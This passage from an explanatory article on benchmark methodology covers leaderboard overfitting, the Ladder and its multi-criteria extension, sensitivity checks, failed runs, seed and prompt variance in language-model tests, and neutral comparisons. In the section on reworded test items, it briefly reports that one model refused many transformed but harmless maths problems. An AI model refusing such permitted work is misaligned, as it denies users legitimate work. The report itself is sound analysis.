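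The falling success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because leading on every criterion gets harder as criteria are added. A method with an 80% chance of leading on each of several independent criteria would lead on all of them 64% of the time with two criteria, 51% with three and 41% with four. Researchers who hid nothing could therefore produce much the same pattern with a very good method.

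Authors who report only one or two criteria aren't necessarily hiding the others. Many probably just report what earlier papers on the same benchmark reported. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers find inconsistent benchmarking across 3867 AI research papers*, the researchers found only one measure for 77.2% of the benchmark data sets, two for 14.4% and three for 6%.

The complete absence of second-best methods is harder to explain. Journals may reject such papers, or authors may not bother to write them, but some methods must be worth publishing despite being slightly less accurate than the best, for example because they are much faster. In *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a Simply Statistics blog post that discusses the survey, a statistician recalls a similar pattern at a genomics meeting. Several speakers presented programs that match short pieces of DNA to a genome. Every speaker's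 table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second, so the statistician concluded only that Bowtie was the best.

### Choosing and weighting the criteria

Using several criteria restricts a team's freedom only if the team can't choose those criteria freely. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018) counted 97 different measures in such competitions, with an average of about three per task. In 77% of cases, organisers gave no reason for their choice, and about half of the measures appeared in only one task. Of the tasks with a final ranking, 57% based it on a single measure, and the others combined their measures in ten different ways. An organiser or developer who wanted a particular result would have had many measures and several ways of combining them to choose from.

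Sauer treats criteria as a way to put an "evaluation perspective" into practice, and holds that this perspective belongs in the research question. A team that asks which classifier is better for screening, where doctors will examine everyone who tests positive, is already treating missed patients as worse than false alarms. It should therefore report sensitivity whatever the result.

The question can also determine the weights. If a missed patient is c times as bad as a false alarm, the new classifier has a weighted error of 20c + 10 and the old one has 5c + 45, so the old classifier is better when c is above about 2.3. Judging by accuracy is equivalent to setting c to 1, which few doctors would accept for a serious disease. But a team that picks c after seeing the table can choose a value that favours either classifier, just as it could by choosing a rule for averaging over data sets.

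If one method is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher under any weighting. The weaker method is said to be dominated, and the methods that are not dominated form the Pareto frontier. With many criteria, few methods are dominated. If two methods are equally likely to lead on each of five unrelated criteria, one of them will lead on all five only 6% of the time. In the other 94% of cases, either method can rank higher, depending on the weighting.

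Weber and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a single overall winner. They suggest ranking the methods on each criterion separately, picking out a group that does consistently well, and then describing how its members differ. For example, researchers comparing programs that sort cells into groups identified the ones that sorted well and then reported how long each took. Weber and colleagues also warn that deciding how to weight the criteria is subjective, and that top methods often differ very little on any one criterion.

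### The Ladder

Extra criteria can make overfitting easier for developers, who may look at them hundreds of times before their method is finished, whereas readers usually see them once, in a finished comparison. The risk depends on how much a developer can learn from scores on a hidden test, which *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied for leaderboards with a single criterion.

Kaggle rounded the scores on its public leaderboard only at the fifth decimal place, so participants could learn something about the correct answers from nearly every submission. A participant could submit many random guesses and use their scores to build an entry that fits the hidden answers by luck. With k submissions and n test items, the leaderboard score can overstate such an entry's performance by order √(k/n).

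The Ladder limits what participants learn:

1. The organisers choose a margin, such as 1 percentage point, and the first entry sets the record.
2. They calculate each new entry's accuracy on the hidden test but do not announce it.
3. If the accuracy beats the record by more than the margin, they publish it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. This becomes the new record.
4. Otherwise they show the old record again.

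Suppose the record is 80%. Entries scoring 80.4% and 80.9% both get the answer "80", so the participant can't tell which was better. An entry scoring 81.3% clears the margin and gets "81". The next entry then has to score above 82% to change the answer.

The protection comes from the small number of possible records. If each record must beat the last by a margin of η on a scale from 0 to 1, there can be only about 1/η records, however many entries people submit. A list of which entries set a record and what the records were contains everything the participants have learnt, and for k entries it takes about (1/η) × log(k/η) bits. If the organisers published every score, participants would keep learning more with each entry.

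Someone with B bits of information can end up at no more than 2^B different final entries. In the worst case, this is like picking the best of 2^B entries that were fixed in advance, which inflates the score by about √(B/n). The margin itself adds an error of up to η. Leaving out constants and minor terms, the total is

η + √(log k / (ηn)).

The best margin is about (log k / n)^(1/3), which balances revealing too much against hiding too much. The total error is then of the same order. Increasing the number of submissions from a thousand to a million doubles log k and raises this error by about a quarter, whereas the √(k/n) error of the ordinary leaderboard grows 32-fold. Blum and Hardt also proved that no scheme can reduce the worst-case error below the order of √(log k / n).

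Organisers may find it hard to choose a margin in advance, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically. A new entry must beat the record holder by at least one standard error of the difference between them on the same test items, which corresponds roughly to a 15% significance level. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because entries depend on earlier feedback and organisers apply the test repeatedly.

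They tested this version against a simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. The final entry was no better than guessing on other data, but the ordinary leaderboard scored it much higher. With the Ladder, the published score was off by no more than one would expect from the luckiest of k random entries. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. Only a few places in the top ten swapped, such as sixth and eighth on the private leaderboard, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the Ladder would have done honest participants little harm.

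One weakness is that a participant can open several accounts and collect separate feedback on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require a test ten times as large. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter version that applies the rule to each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, so it doesn't need to assume one account per participant.

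They also suggest that developers may follow something like the Ladder without knowing it. A developer who keeps a change only when it clearly beats the previous best ignores most of the information in the scores. This might be one reason ImageNet and most Kaggle test sets remained reliable despite so much reuse.

### More criteria, more records

The argument for the Ladder depends on having a single record to beat. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) examined what happens when benchmark users can weight the criteria as they like. They give an example with two criteria and three profiles, where a profile is a model's list of losses. Lower losses are better.

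| | Loss on criterion 1 | Equal weights | Loss on criterion 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 (0.1, 0.9) | **0.1** | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Model 2 (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.4 |
| Model 3 (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | **0.1** |

Suppose developers submit the models in this order. If the leaderboard uses equal weights, model 2 sets a new record and model 3 does not, so model 3's developer learns very little. If users can ask for any weighting, model 3 also sets a record, because it has the lowest loss when all the weight is on criterion 2, and the leaderboard has to report something about every model.

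Allouah and Duchi measure this effect by the frontier capacity, which is the length of the longest possible sequence of profiles in which each new one beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some allowed weighting. With one criterion and a margin of 0.1, the capacity is 11, since a loss can fall from 1 to 0 in ten steps. With ten criteria and the same margin, it is 101 if users may look at only one criterion at a time. But if users may combine the criteria in any proportion, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria if the margin is small enough.

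Their main theorem concerns the smallest test set that allows a leaderboard to report the best score so far accurately, under every weighting, after k submissions. Let d be the number of criteria and n* the number of test items needed. For a fixed level of accuracy and a fixed, small risk of failure,

- n* grows in proportion to log k if d is fixed;
- n* grows in proportion to √k if d is at least C log k, where C is a constant.

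With a fixed number of criteria, going from a thousand submissions to a million roughly doubles the factor in the required test size that depends on k. In the second case, the same increase multiplies the required test size by about 32. The second case begins at a low number of criteria, because log k is only about 7 for a thousand submissions and 14 for a million. The theorem doesn't give a value for C, so the organisers of a benchmark with twenty tasks can't use it to determine which case applies. Between the two cases, the required test size grows exponentially with d, up to constants and logarithmic factors, until it reaches the order of √k.

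The proof constructs a case where every submission sets a record under some weighting. Each published record then partly reflects chance features of the hidden sample, which developers can exploit in their next submission. Developers are in effect asking k questions about the sample, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. Statisticians already knew that this general problem requires a test set with on the order of √k examples, even if the organisers add random noise to the answers.

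Publishing less information doesn't necessarily help. Allouah and Duchi showed that the √k requirement remains when the leaderboard names an approximately best model and gives no scores. It also remains when the weightings are fixed before the first submission, so it doesn't depend on users choosing difficult ones as they submit.

### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

Because the worst case in a proof may be far from what happens in practice, Allouah and Duchi simulated attacks on archived results from four benchmarks that test language models on five to ten criteria. Two were versions of HELM, which covers many kinds of task. The others were LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which focuses on models with downloadable weights.

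The simulated attacker submitted random mixtures of two existing models and used the published feedback to build one final entry. It made 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the other benchmarks. In one version, the attacker saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission dominated, while in the other it saw only new records in the overall score. The final entry counted as a false winner if it ranked first among the real models on the reused test items but not on held-out ones.

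| Benchmark | Criteria | False winners, task scores | False winners, single score | Mixtures with feedback, task scores | Mixtures with feedback, single score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 1,018 | 2.2 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 529 | 2.3 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 12,964 | 0.01 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100% | 61.2% | 1,787 | 1.8 |
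| Average | | 95.2% | 48.5% | | |

The final entry did not rank first on the held-out items in any of the 250 trials per benchmark, so all of its first places were false. The last two columns, which give averages per trial, show why task scores helped the attacker so much. On HELM Lite, with ten criteria, more than a third of the random mixtures were undominated when they arrived and so received feedback. Hardly any of them set a record in the overall score, so feedback based on that score alone gave the attacker almost nothing to use.

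HELM Lite also accounts for much of the difference between the averages. Without it, the average false-winner rates would be about 94% with task scores and 64% with a single score, so a single score was far from safe on the other three benchmarks. However, the single score was published without the Ladder's margin, so the attacker learnt of every new record, no matter how small. When Allouah and Duchi published only improvements of more than 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities, the rate fell to 8.4% for the single score but only to 66.8% for task scores. Much larger margins would have reduced the rate further, but they also keep real improvements from being published.

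False winners were easier to produce here than they might be elsewhere. The attacker started with two strong models that tended to fail on different questions, and one of them already ranked first on two of the benchmarks. The final entry also had few rivals on some benchmarks, such as Open LLM, where it was compared with only seven real models. But these advantages applied equally to both kinds of feedback, so they don't explain why task scores led to more false winners.

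Allouah and Duchi stress that they don't know how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Developers want to build better models and don't normally submit thousands of random mixtures. Their models also tend to make similar mistakes, which may reduce overfitting, as it seems to have done on ImageNet. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons influenced later models and check whether the gains persist on new test items. The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle don't answer the question, because they come mostly from tests with one main score.

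The number of submissions is plausible because, if a benchmark's questions and answers are public, developers can score as many versions as they like on their own computers, and nobody else will know how many they tried. A limit on submissions to the official leaderboard does not prevent this.

### A Ladder for several criteria

Allouah and Duchi show why the Ladder can't be repaired by checking whether each new model sets a record under the current user's weighting of the criteria. Suppose the first model has losses of 0 and 1 on two criteria, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and the current user cares only about the first criterion. The second model is no improvement for this user, so the leaderboard discards it. If the next user cares only about the second criterion, the leaderboard has already discarded a model with zero loss for that user.

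Their own scheme, the Frontier Ladder, keeps a list of profiles that have set a record. For each new submission, it calculates the largest improvement over this list under any allowed weighting. It then compares that improvement with the margin, adding random noise to the comparison. The submission's profile goes on the list, also with noise added, only if it passes. The scheme uses this list to answer users, whatever weighting they ask for.

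The noise makes each answer depend less on any single test item, so developers learn less about the hidden sample. The number of test items needed grows roughly with the square root of the frontier capacity, and for a fixed number of criteria it depends on k only through logarithms. When many criteria make the capacity very large, a simpler scheme that adds noise to every answer works better and needs on the order of √k test items.

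The Frontier Ladder is so far a theoretical result. The experiments on the four benchmarks tested a margin across weightings, but without the noise. Allouah and Duchi ask whether simpler, less demanding schemes could work with tests of realistic size. Organisers could also restrict the weightings they support. If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, the capacity grows in proportion to the number of criteria instead of exponentially, but anyone who needs a model that balances two tasks gets no reliable answer.

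### Feedback during development and after it

The survey by Norel and colleagues and the theorem of Allouah and Duchi seem to support opposite advice because they concern different stages of the work. A reader who sees all the criteria once, after development has ended, can spot a method that does well only on the criterion its developers favoured. But if developers see all the criteria after every trial, they have more scores to fit, which helps them overfit.

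Organisers who control the test can limit how far developers tune their systems to individual criteria. During development, they might give developers only one combined score, published only when it clearly improves, and then release the scores on all the criteria at the end. Calculating the final results on held-out data would be safer still. Organisers of a public benchmark lack this control, so readers can only hope that developers did not use every task score as a guide.

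Overfitting can be hard to prevent with little data. *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis* describes a competition to predict how patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, would fare. The organisers had a test set of only 100 patients, which they used for both the weekly leaderboard and the final ranking. They scored predictions on two criteria and let teams test once a week for twelve weeks, drawing a different subset of about 75 patients each time to prevent overfitting. Two subsets share about 56 patients on average, so a team that did well by luck one week would probably keep much of that advantage the next.

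In one part of the competition, the best result in any week was 6.2% higher than the first week's best on one criterion and 9.2% higher on the other. The best average of the two criteria rose by 6.3%. Real progress, overfitting and the growing number of teams may each account for some of these gains. Separating their effects would have required results on other patients.

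## Changing small parts of the evaluation to see whether the result holds

The old classifier has the higher mean accuracy across the five hospitals, but the new one has the higher median. If the team leaves out hospital 5, the new classifier is ahead on both. A sensitivity check shows such reversals if the team reports all the results.

### One change at a time or all combinations

The team first lists its free choices. For each one, it chooses a few options that a competent colleague could defend, ideally before seeing any results. It then repeats the evaluation with these options and reports how much the new classifier's lead changes and which options reverse it. Some repeats take almost no extra computation because the team can apply a different average or criterion to stored predictions. Others, such as retuning the old classifier, require new runs.

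The procedure that requires the least work is to change one choice at a time, restoring each before changing the next. For ten choices with three options each, this takes 21 variants of the design, compared with 59,049 for all combinations. But it can miss a reversal, as the hospital data show.

| New classifier's lead (points) | All five hospitals | Without hospital 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | −1.2 | +1.0 |
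| Median | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Suppose the team originally used the median and left out hospital 5. The new classifier's lead stays at 1 point if the team either switches to the mean or restores hospital 5, so testing each change separately would lead it to report a stable result. But if the team makes both changes together, the old classifier wins. The new classifier did very badly at hospital 5, and the size of that drop affects the comparison only when the team includes the hospital and uses the mean.

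Changing one thing at a time can also make a method look worse than it is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) varied the settings of several popular reinforcement-learning algorithms one by one. When they gave one of them, PPO, a larger network, its average score on a simulated running task fell from 2,201 to −1,180. They point out that a larger network may need changes to other settings, such as the learning rate. Testing only the larger network would therefore make PPO seem to fail, even though an experienced user would have adjusted the other settings too.

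If there are too many combinations to run, the team can test a random sample. Three hundred variants are enough to estimate the share in which the new classifier performs better to within about 6 percentage points.

### 288 variants of one study

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, tried all combinations on a real study. An earlier benchmark had compared 13 methods that predict how long cancer patients will survive, using 18 data sets with clinical records and several kinds of molecular measurement. Nießl and colleagues kept its results and varied four choices:

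- For the data sets they had nine options. They used all 18, or split them at the median by number of patients, number of patients with an event such as death, number of clinical variables or total number of variables, and kept one half.
- They had two criteria. The integrated Brier score measures the error in the predicted survival probabilities, while the C-index measures only whether a method puts patients in the right order of risk.
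- They had four rules for filling in the scores of failed runs.
- They had four rules of aggregation: the mean, the median, the mean rank and the number of data sets on which a method came first.

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 variants, each with its own ranking of the 13 methods. Eight methods ranked first in at least one variant, and four more ranked second in at least one. The remaining method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, makes the same prediction for every patient, yet it came third in some variants. Ten of the methods were last or tied for last at least once.

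Some methods still did better than others overall. A reference method that uses only the clinical variables ranked first or second in about half of the variants, and it was one of three methods that never came last. Anyone who wanted to promote a weaker method would have had to find one of the few variants in which it ranked well.

Nießl and colleagues think that only a cheat would try all 288 variants, so they also simulated a more ordinary kind of selection. For each method, they started from the original study's design and went through the four choices in a fixed order, keeping whichever option gave that method the best rank. They started with the rule for failed runs, then moved on to aggregation, the criterion and the data sets, because they expected researchers to feel less uneasy about changing a technical detail than about changing the criterion or the data.

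Someone who optimises this way looks at only 16 of the 288 variants. Even so, eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven methods needed at most two changes to reach their best rank in this process. When the data sets were chosen first, that choice was the only useful step for many methods. The methods also ended up with worse ranks when the starting design used the C-index.

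Part of this spread is chance. Eight of the nine options for the data use only 8 to 10 data sets, and halving the number of data sets raises the standard error of an average by about 40%. Many of the 13 methods also performed almost equally well, so small random differences could move a method several places in the ranking. Nießl and colleagues acknowledge that ranks don't show the size of the differences and that significance tests might have given more stable results. They add that researchers would then have to choose among several tests.

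### Mapping the variants

To see which choices mattered, Nießl and colleagues used multidimensional unfolding, a technique that psychologists developed for data on preferences. It placed the 288 variants of the evaluation and the 13 methods on one map, with each variant close to the methods that ranked highly under it.

A computer finds the positions by moving the points until the distances on the map fit the ranks as well as possible. The distances only have to rise with the ranks, so the second-ranked method doesn't need to be exactly twice as far away as the first. The computer minimises the sum of squared differences between the actual distances and the nearest ones that would follow this order, with a penalty that stops it from making all the distances equal.

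Two variants that lie close together produce similar rankings. Nießl and colleagues therefore drew a line from each variant that used the original option for a choice to the variants that differed from it only in that choice. For the criterion there are 144 such lines. Each line represents a single change, but together they show the effect of changing the criterion under every combination of the other three choices. Changing one thing at a time from a single starting point would show that effect under only one combination.

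Changing the criterion usually produced a long line. The variants formed two clusters, one for each criterion, and the C-index cluster was tighter, so the other choices mattered less under that criterion. The choice of data sets had the next largest effect. Within each cluster, variants that used small data sets lay roughly opposite those that used large ones, with the variants that used all 18 in between. The aggregation method usually had a smaller effect, and the rule for failed runs had the smallest. But the longest line on the map came from changing the aggregation method from the mean to the median, so a choice that usually has a smaller effect can still have a large one in a particular case.

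A further analysis used random groups of 1 to 17 data sets and produced 774 rankings. The rankings varied more when the groups were smaller.

The map is an approximation, because a perfect fit for thirteen methods would usually need about thirteen dimensions, and a page has two. It is useful for finding the choices that deserve attention, but the ranks themselves are a safer guide to how many places a method moves when the criterion changes.

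### Runs that fail

Programs sometimes crash, run out of memory or fail to find a solution, which leaves an empty cell in the results table. How researchers handle that cell can decide the comparison. In the survival study, for instance, suppose a method's successful runs on one data set have an average Brier score of 0.15, where lower is better and 0.25 corresponds to guessing. If 30% of its runs failed, the four rules would fill the gaps with 0.15, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25.

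Readers seldom learn how researchers handled failed runs. Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) reviewed 482 simulation studies from four journals in *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*. Only 23% mentioned whether any runs had failed, and 14% explained how the researchers had dealt with failures. Some of the studies that didn't mention failures may have had none, but readers can't tell which.

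In *Rethinking the handling of method failure in comparison studies*, Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2024) use an invented example to show how the common ways of handling such failures mislead. In the example, method A fails on 20% of the data sets and method B never fails.

| Mean accuracy | All data sets | Data sets on which A works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | no result | 85% |
| Method B | 72% | 85% |

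If the researchers drop the failures for A only, they compare 85% with 72%, and A looks 13 points better because its average leaves out the hard cases. If they drop those data sets for both methods, A and B tie, although B is more useful because it always produces a result. Wünsch and colleagues think filling the gaps with estimates is no better. Estimating a missing value assumes that the value exists but wasn't recorded, and a method that can't handle a data set has no accuracy on it.

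They recommend asking what a user would do after a failure. Most would try something else, so researchers can evaluate the rule "use A, and use B if A fails". In the example, B must have an accuracy of 20% on the data sets where A fails. The rule's overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 20% = 72%, the same as B alone, so a user would gain nothing from trying A first. The drawback is that the score now describes a pair of methods and depends on the choice of fallback.

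The way researchers handle failed runs can change how methods rank, even when failures are rare. Wünsch and colleagues simulated studies of 50 people and compared five ways of estimating an odds ratio, a measure of how strongly an exposure is linked to a disease. Some of the formulas break down when a study has nobody in one of the four groups (exposed or unexposed, with or without the disease). In two of their settings this happened in just under 1.3% of the simulated studies, yet the ranking of the five estimators depended on whether the researchers dropped those studies for all estimators or only for the ones that had failed.

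Pawel and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of methods for meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, and found that one method looked too cautious or too lax depending on how they handled other methods' failures. One of the methods compared, p-curve, uses only the statistically significant studies and fails if there are too few of them. In a setting with no true effect, it failed in 77% of repetitions. Across all repetitions in that setting, ordinary random-effects meta-analysis wrongly reported an effect about 2% of the time, well below the intended 5%. When Pawel and colleagues dropped every repetition in which any method had failed, the error rate of random-effects meta-analysis rose to about 7%. The remaining repetitions were mostly those in which several studies had reached significance by luck, which makes random-effects meta-analysis more likely to report a false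 effect.

The way a study handles failed runs can affect practice for decades. Many medical researchers follow a rule that a logistic regression needs ten patients with the outcome for every predictor. According to Pawel and colleagues, the rule goes back to a simulation study cited more than 8,000 times, and later work traced that study's findings to how it had handled failed runs.

Both groups advise researchers to report how often each method failed and to show the results under more than one rule for handling failures. Researchers can also choose their rules in advance. An example protocol in *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) excludes failed runs without replacing them, and allows a change of settings only if more than 10% fail or other serious problems arise. Wünsch and colleagues recommend a small pilot study first, because it is hard to plan for failures nobody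 has seen yet.

### Seeds, prompts and sampling settings

One simple sensitivity check is to run the same program again with a different random seed. Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on the simulated running task, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016), so a paper could have presented them as two different algorithms and reported that one was better. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and a few of these will look extreme by chance, so the experiment shows that such a result can happen but not how often. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that none of the papers Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used more than five seeds, so small numbers of runs were normal at the time.

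Results can still depend on the seed even when software makes training runs exactly repeatable. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a system for training simulated robots, reports that five training runs with the same seed produced identical learning curves, while five with different seeds produced widely varying ones. Publishing the seed therefore lets others reproduce a result exactly, but doesn't show whether it holds for other seeds.

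Evaluating language models involves more choices of this kind, because the models usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is, and top-p removes the least likely words from the list. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small models on mathematics benchmarks and varied these settings one at a time. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, scores varied by up to 15 points with the random seed. Even when averaged over several seeds, scores varied by up to 15 points with temperature and 8 with top-p.

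One model's average also differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Part of that gap is probably due to chance. If each average covered ten runs, as elsewhere in the study, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of the five.

The wording and layout of the prompt also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did worse without the layout used in their training. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites earlier work in which format changes that kept the meaning moved accuracy by up to 76 points on a single task.

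Variation this large can make a model appear to have improved when it hasn't. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point for many of the models in the study, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Two equally good models that vary this much will differ by ten points or more about one time in seven if each is run once. A team that ran one model with 20 seeds and reported the best result would, on average, overstate the model's mean score by about 9 points.

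Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published improvements to this model under one set-up, with ten seeds on the smaller benchmarks. The developers of OpenRS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several of these benchmarks. In the retest, the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, and none was significantly better than the starting model. Among the models trained from it by reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR was clearly better across benchmarks. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, a gain of 8.3 points, which is slightly less than the gain from reporting the starting model's best of 20 seeds without any further training.

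They recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks and the best temperature for each model, since a shared temperature might favour one model. Choosing that temperature on the test problems would reintroduce selection bias. If a team tried eleven temperatures with ten runs each and temperature made no difference, the best average would still be about 2.4 points too high. The team can avoid this by choosing the temperature on other problems.

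More seeds also can't make up for a small test, because every run uses the same problems. FastCuRL, another model in the comparison, beat the starting point by 7.6 points on the 2024 problems but by only 4.7 on those from 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues read smaller gains on the newer problems as a sign of overfitting. With 30 problems in each set, some of the difference could also come from which problems the competition happened to include.

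### Reworded and renumbered test items

Researchers can also change the test items instead of how they run the test. If a model solves a problem about Anna's 12 apples, it should also solve one about Ben's 17 pears. This checks the method rather than the evaluation design. All the models might score lower on the altered problems but keep the same ranking. The comparison between them would then be sound, but the original scores would have overstated what they could do.

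The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic from 2024, which generated new versions of 100 school problems from templates. Golsefid reports that adding a single clause that seemed relevant but wasn't reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Golsefid expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 altered ones and graded them by how much the text had changed. The four models tested, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were not the strongest of 2026, but the better ones handled rewording, typing errors and changed layout well. All four did badly when the text also contained instructions that conflicted with the task.

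Harsher changes separate the models more clearly. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 transformations to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, such as reversing the words or interleaving two problems, and told the models how to undo each one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Models with downloadable weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and all of it on some transformations. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the transformed problems. This again raises the question of how to count failed runs, because a refusal marked as a wrong answer is weak evidence about mathematical ability.

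Golikov and colleagues prefer these transformations to new numbers, arguing that a model that fails on a renumbered problem may have reasoned correctly and made a mistake in harder arithmetic. But the transformations are less suited to detecting overfitting, because even a model that had never seen an AIME problem would have to unscramble the text before solving it. The researchers also found that models with downloadable weights did worse on an ordinary problem when they had to solve several others first, so long working can lower scores by itself. New numbers test more directly for memorised answers, provided the arithmetic stays about as hard.

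Altered items also need checking, because new numbers can make a problem unsolvable and a paraphrase can change its meaning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a check in which a stronger model answered the original and altered versions. Agreement between its answers to the original and paraphrased problems often exceeded 95%.

Some designs exaggerate how much accuracy drops when problems are altered. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) tests models on altered versions of problems that they, or the model that supplied the problems, had already solved. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts the cases in which a model gets the original right and the altered version wrong. A model with an 80% chance of solving any version of a problem will fail on 20% of the altered versions of problems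 it has just solved, even if it has memorised nothing. Making the model deterministic doesn't fully solve this, because any small change of wording can tip a borderline answer either way. A fairer count would subtract the cases in which the model gets the original wrong and the altered version right.

A related problem is that scattered errors can make a model's answers inconsistent even when the wording has no effect. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on mathematical theorems, each presented in several equivalent forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 86% of the time but gave consistent answers on only 50% of the theorems. DeepSeek V3 was right 96.4% of the time and consistent on 82%. Scattered errors would produce about the same gaps: if each theorem had five versions and errors were independent, the two models would be consistent on 47% and 83% of the theorems. The figures suggest that the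 errors are not concentrated in a few hard theorems, but to show that the wording causes them, researchers would also have to ask the same question several times in the same words.

### What a stable result leaves open

A sensitivity check covers only the choices that researchers think to change. Nießl and colleagues did not vary the tuning of the 13 methods, and they took all their data from one cancer research programme. Even a method that had come first in all 288 variants might have lost to a better-tuned rival or on data from elsewhere.

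The researchers also choose the changes, and they may prefer ones that are unlikely to alter the result. A team could vary the random seed and the rounding, find that its classifier always wins, and call the result robust. Even if the team chooses the variants honestly, the share that favour its classifier isn't the probability that the classifier is better. In the hospital example, the new classifier wins in three of four variants. If the team added a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest hospital, the new classifier would win in five of six, even though nobody had learnt anything new about it. Reporting that the old classifier wins only if hospital 5 counts in full is more informative, because readers can then decide whether it should.

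Some changes to an evaluation also change the question it answers. A doctor who wants to tell patients their chance of surviving five years needs accurate probabilities, which the Brier score measures. The C-index measures only whether patients are ranked correctly by risk, which is enough for a hospital that wants to treat those at highest risk first. If different methods win on these two criteria, both results can be correct. In the 288 variants, the rankings moved most when the criterion or the data sets changed, and these are also the choices most likely to change what a study is about. Some of the apparent instability may therefore come from mixing several questions. Golsefid's test explicitly changes the question in one group of problems, which are altered to have no answer, so the model should say so instead of calculating.

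Finally, a sensitivity check is much better at detecting an evaluation design chosen to favour a method than a method tuned to the data. All 288 variants reuse the same 18 data sets. If developers had tuned a method on those data, it could lead under most criteria, ways of averaging and rules for failed runs, and the check would make its lead look more trustworthy. Only data not used in development could reveal the problem.

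## Comparisons by researchers with no stake in the outcome

A sensitivity check leaves every choice with the people who built the new classifier. A hospital statistician deciding which of the two programs to buy might also make mistakes, but has no reason to search hospital 5's records for gaps just because the new classifier did badly there.

### What makes a comparison neutral

Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, set three conditions for a neutral comparison study:

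- The comparison is the main purpose of the paper, so the paper doesn't introduce a new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months earlier is less neutral than someone who has used several of them in consulting work.
- The authors choose the criteria, methods and data sets in a rational way. For example, they might include every method that at least three applied studies have used.

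In a later paper, Boulesteix and colleagues add to the second condition that a study's authors should, at least as a group, know all the methods about equally well. They admit that few studies manage this.

The 2013 paper also surveyed seven journals in bioinformatics, statistics and machine learning, and found 55 papers from 2010 to 2012 that compared classifiers on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that the new method was worse than existing ones. Roughly a third of the 43 claimed that it was better in general, another third that it was as accurate and had some further advantage such as speed, and the rest only that it did about as well. The other 12 papers compared existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

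Such a record can arise without dishonest or careless comparisons. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that have the same idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets a good result by luck, and one adjusts the method until it wins on the test data. Readers see two papers, both favourable. Researchers making a neutral comparison can report that the idea failed, because they have a publishable paper whichever method wins.

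However, the 12 pure comparisons were no larger than the other studies. They used a median of five data sets, far too few to detect a difference of a few points between classifiers.

### The same pairs of methods, compared again

In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) looked for pairs of methods that other researchers had compared again, because a count of winners doesn't show how much of a new method's lead is real. They chose programs that clean up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places on human DNA. Researchers had proposed dozens of these programs within a few years and compared them often.

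Suppose a team introduces method B and compares it with an older method A, hoping B will win. Another team later introduces method C and compares it with both. The second team wants C to win but has no stake in whether A or B does better, so Buchka and colleagues counted its comparison of A and B as neutral. They also included studies that introduced no method, and used 27 papers in total.

Many of the papers contained several substudies, each on a different aspect of performance. Buchka and colleagues first took each paper's overall ranking, leaving out substudies that covered only some of the methods. This gave 19 pairs of methods. They then counted every substudy separately, which gave 28 pairs. A tie counted as half a win.

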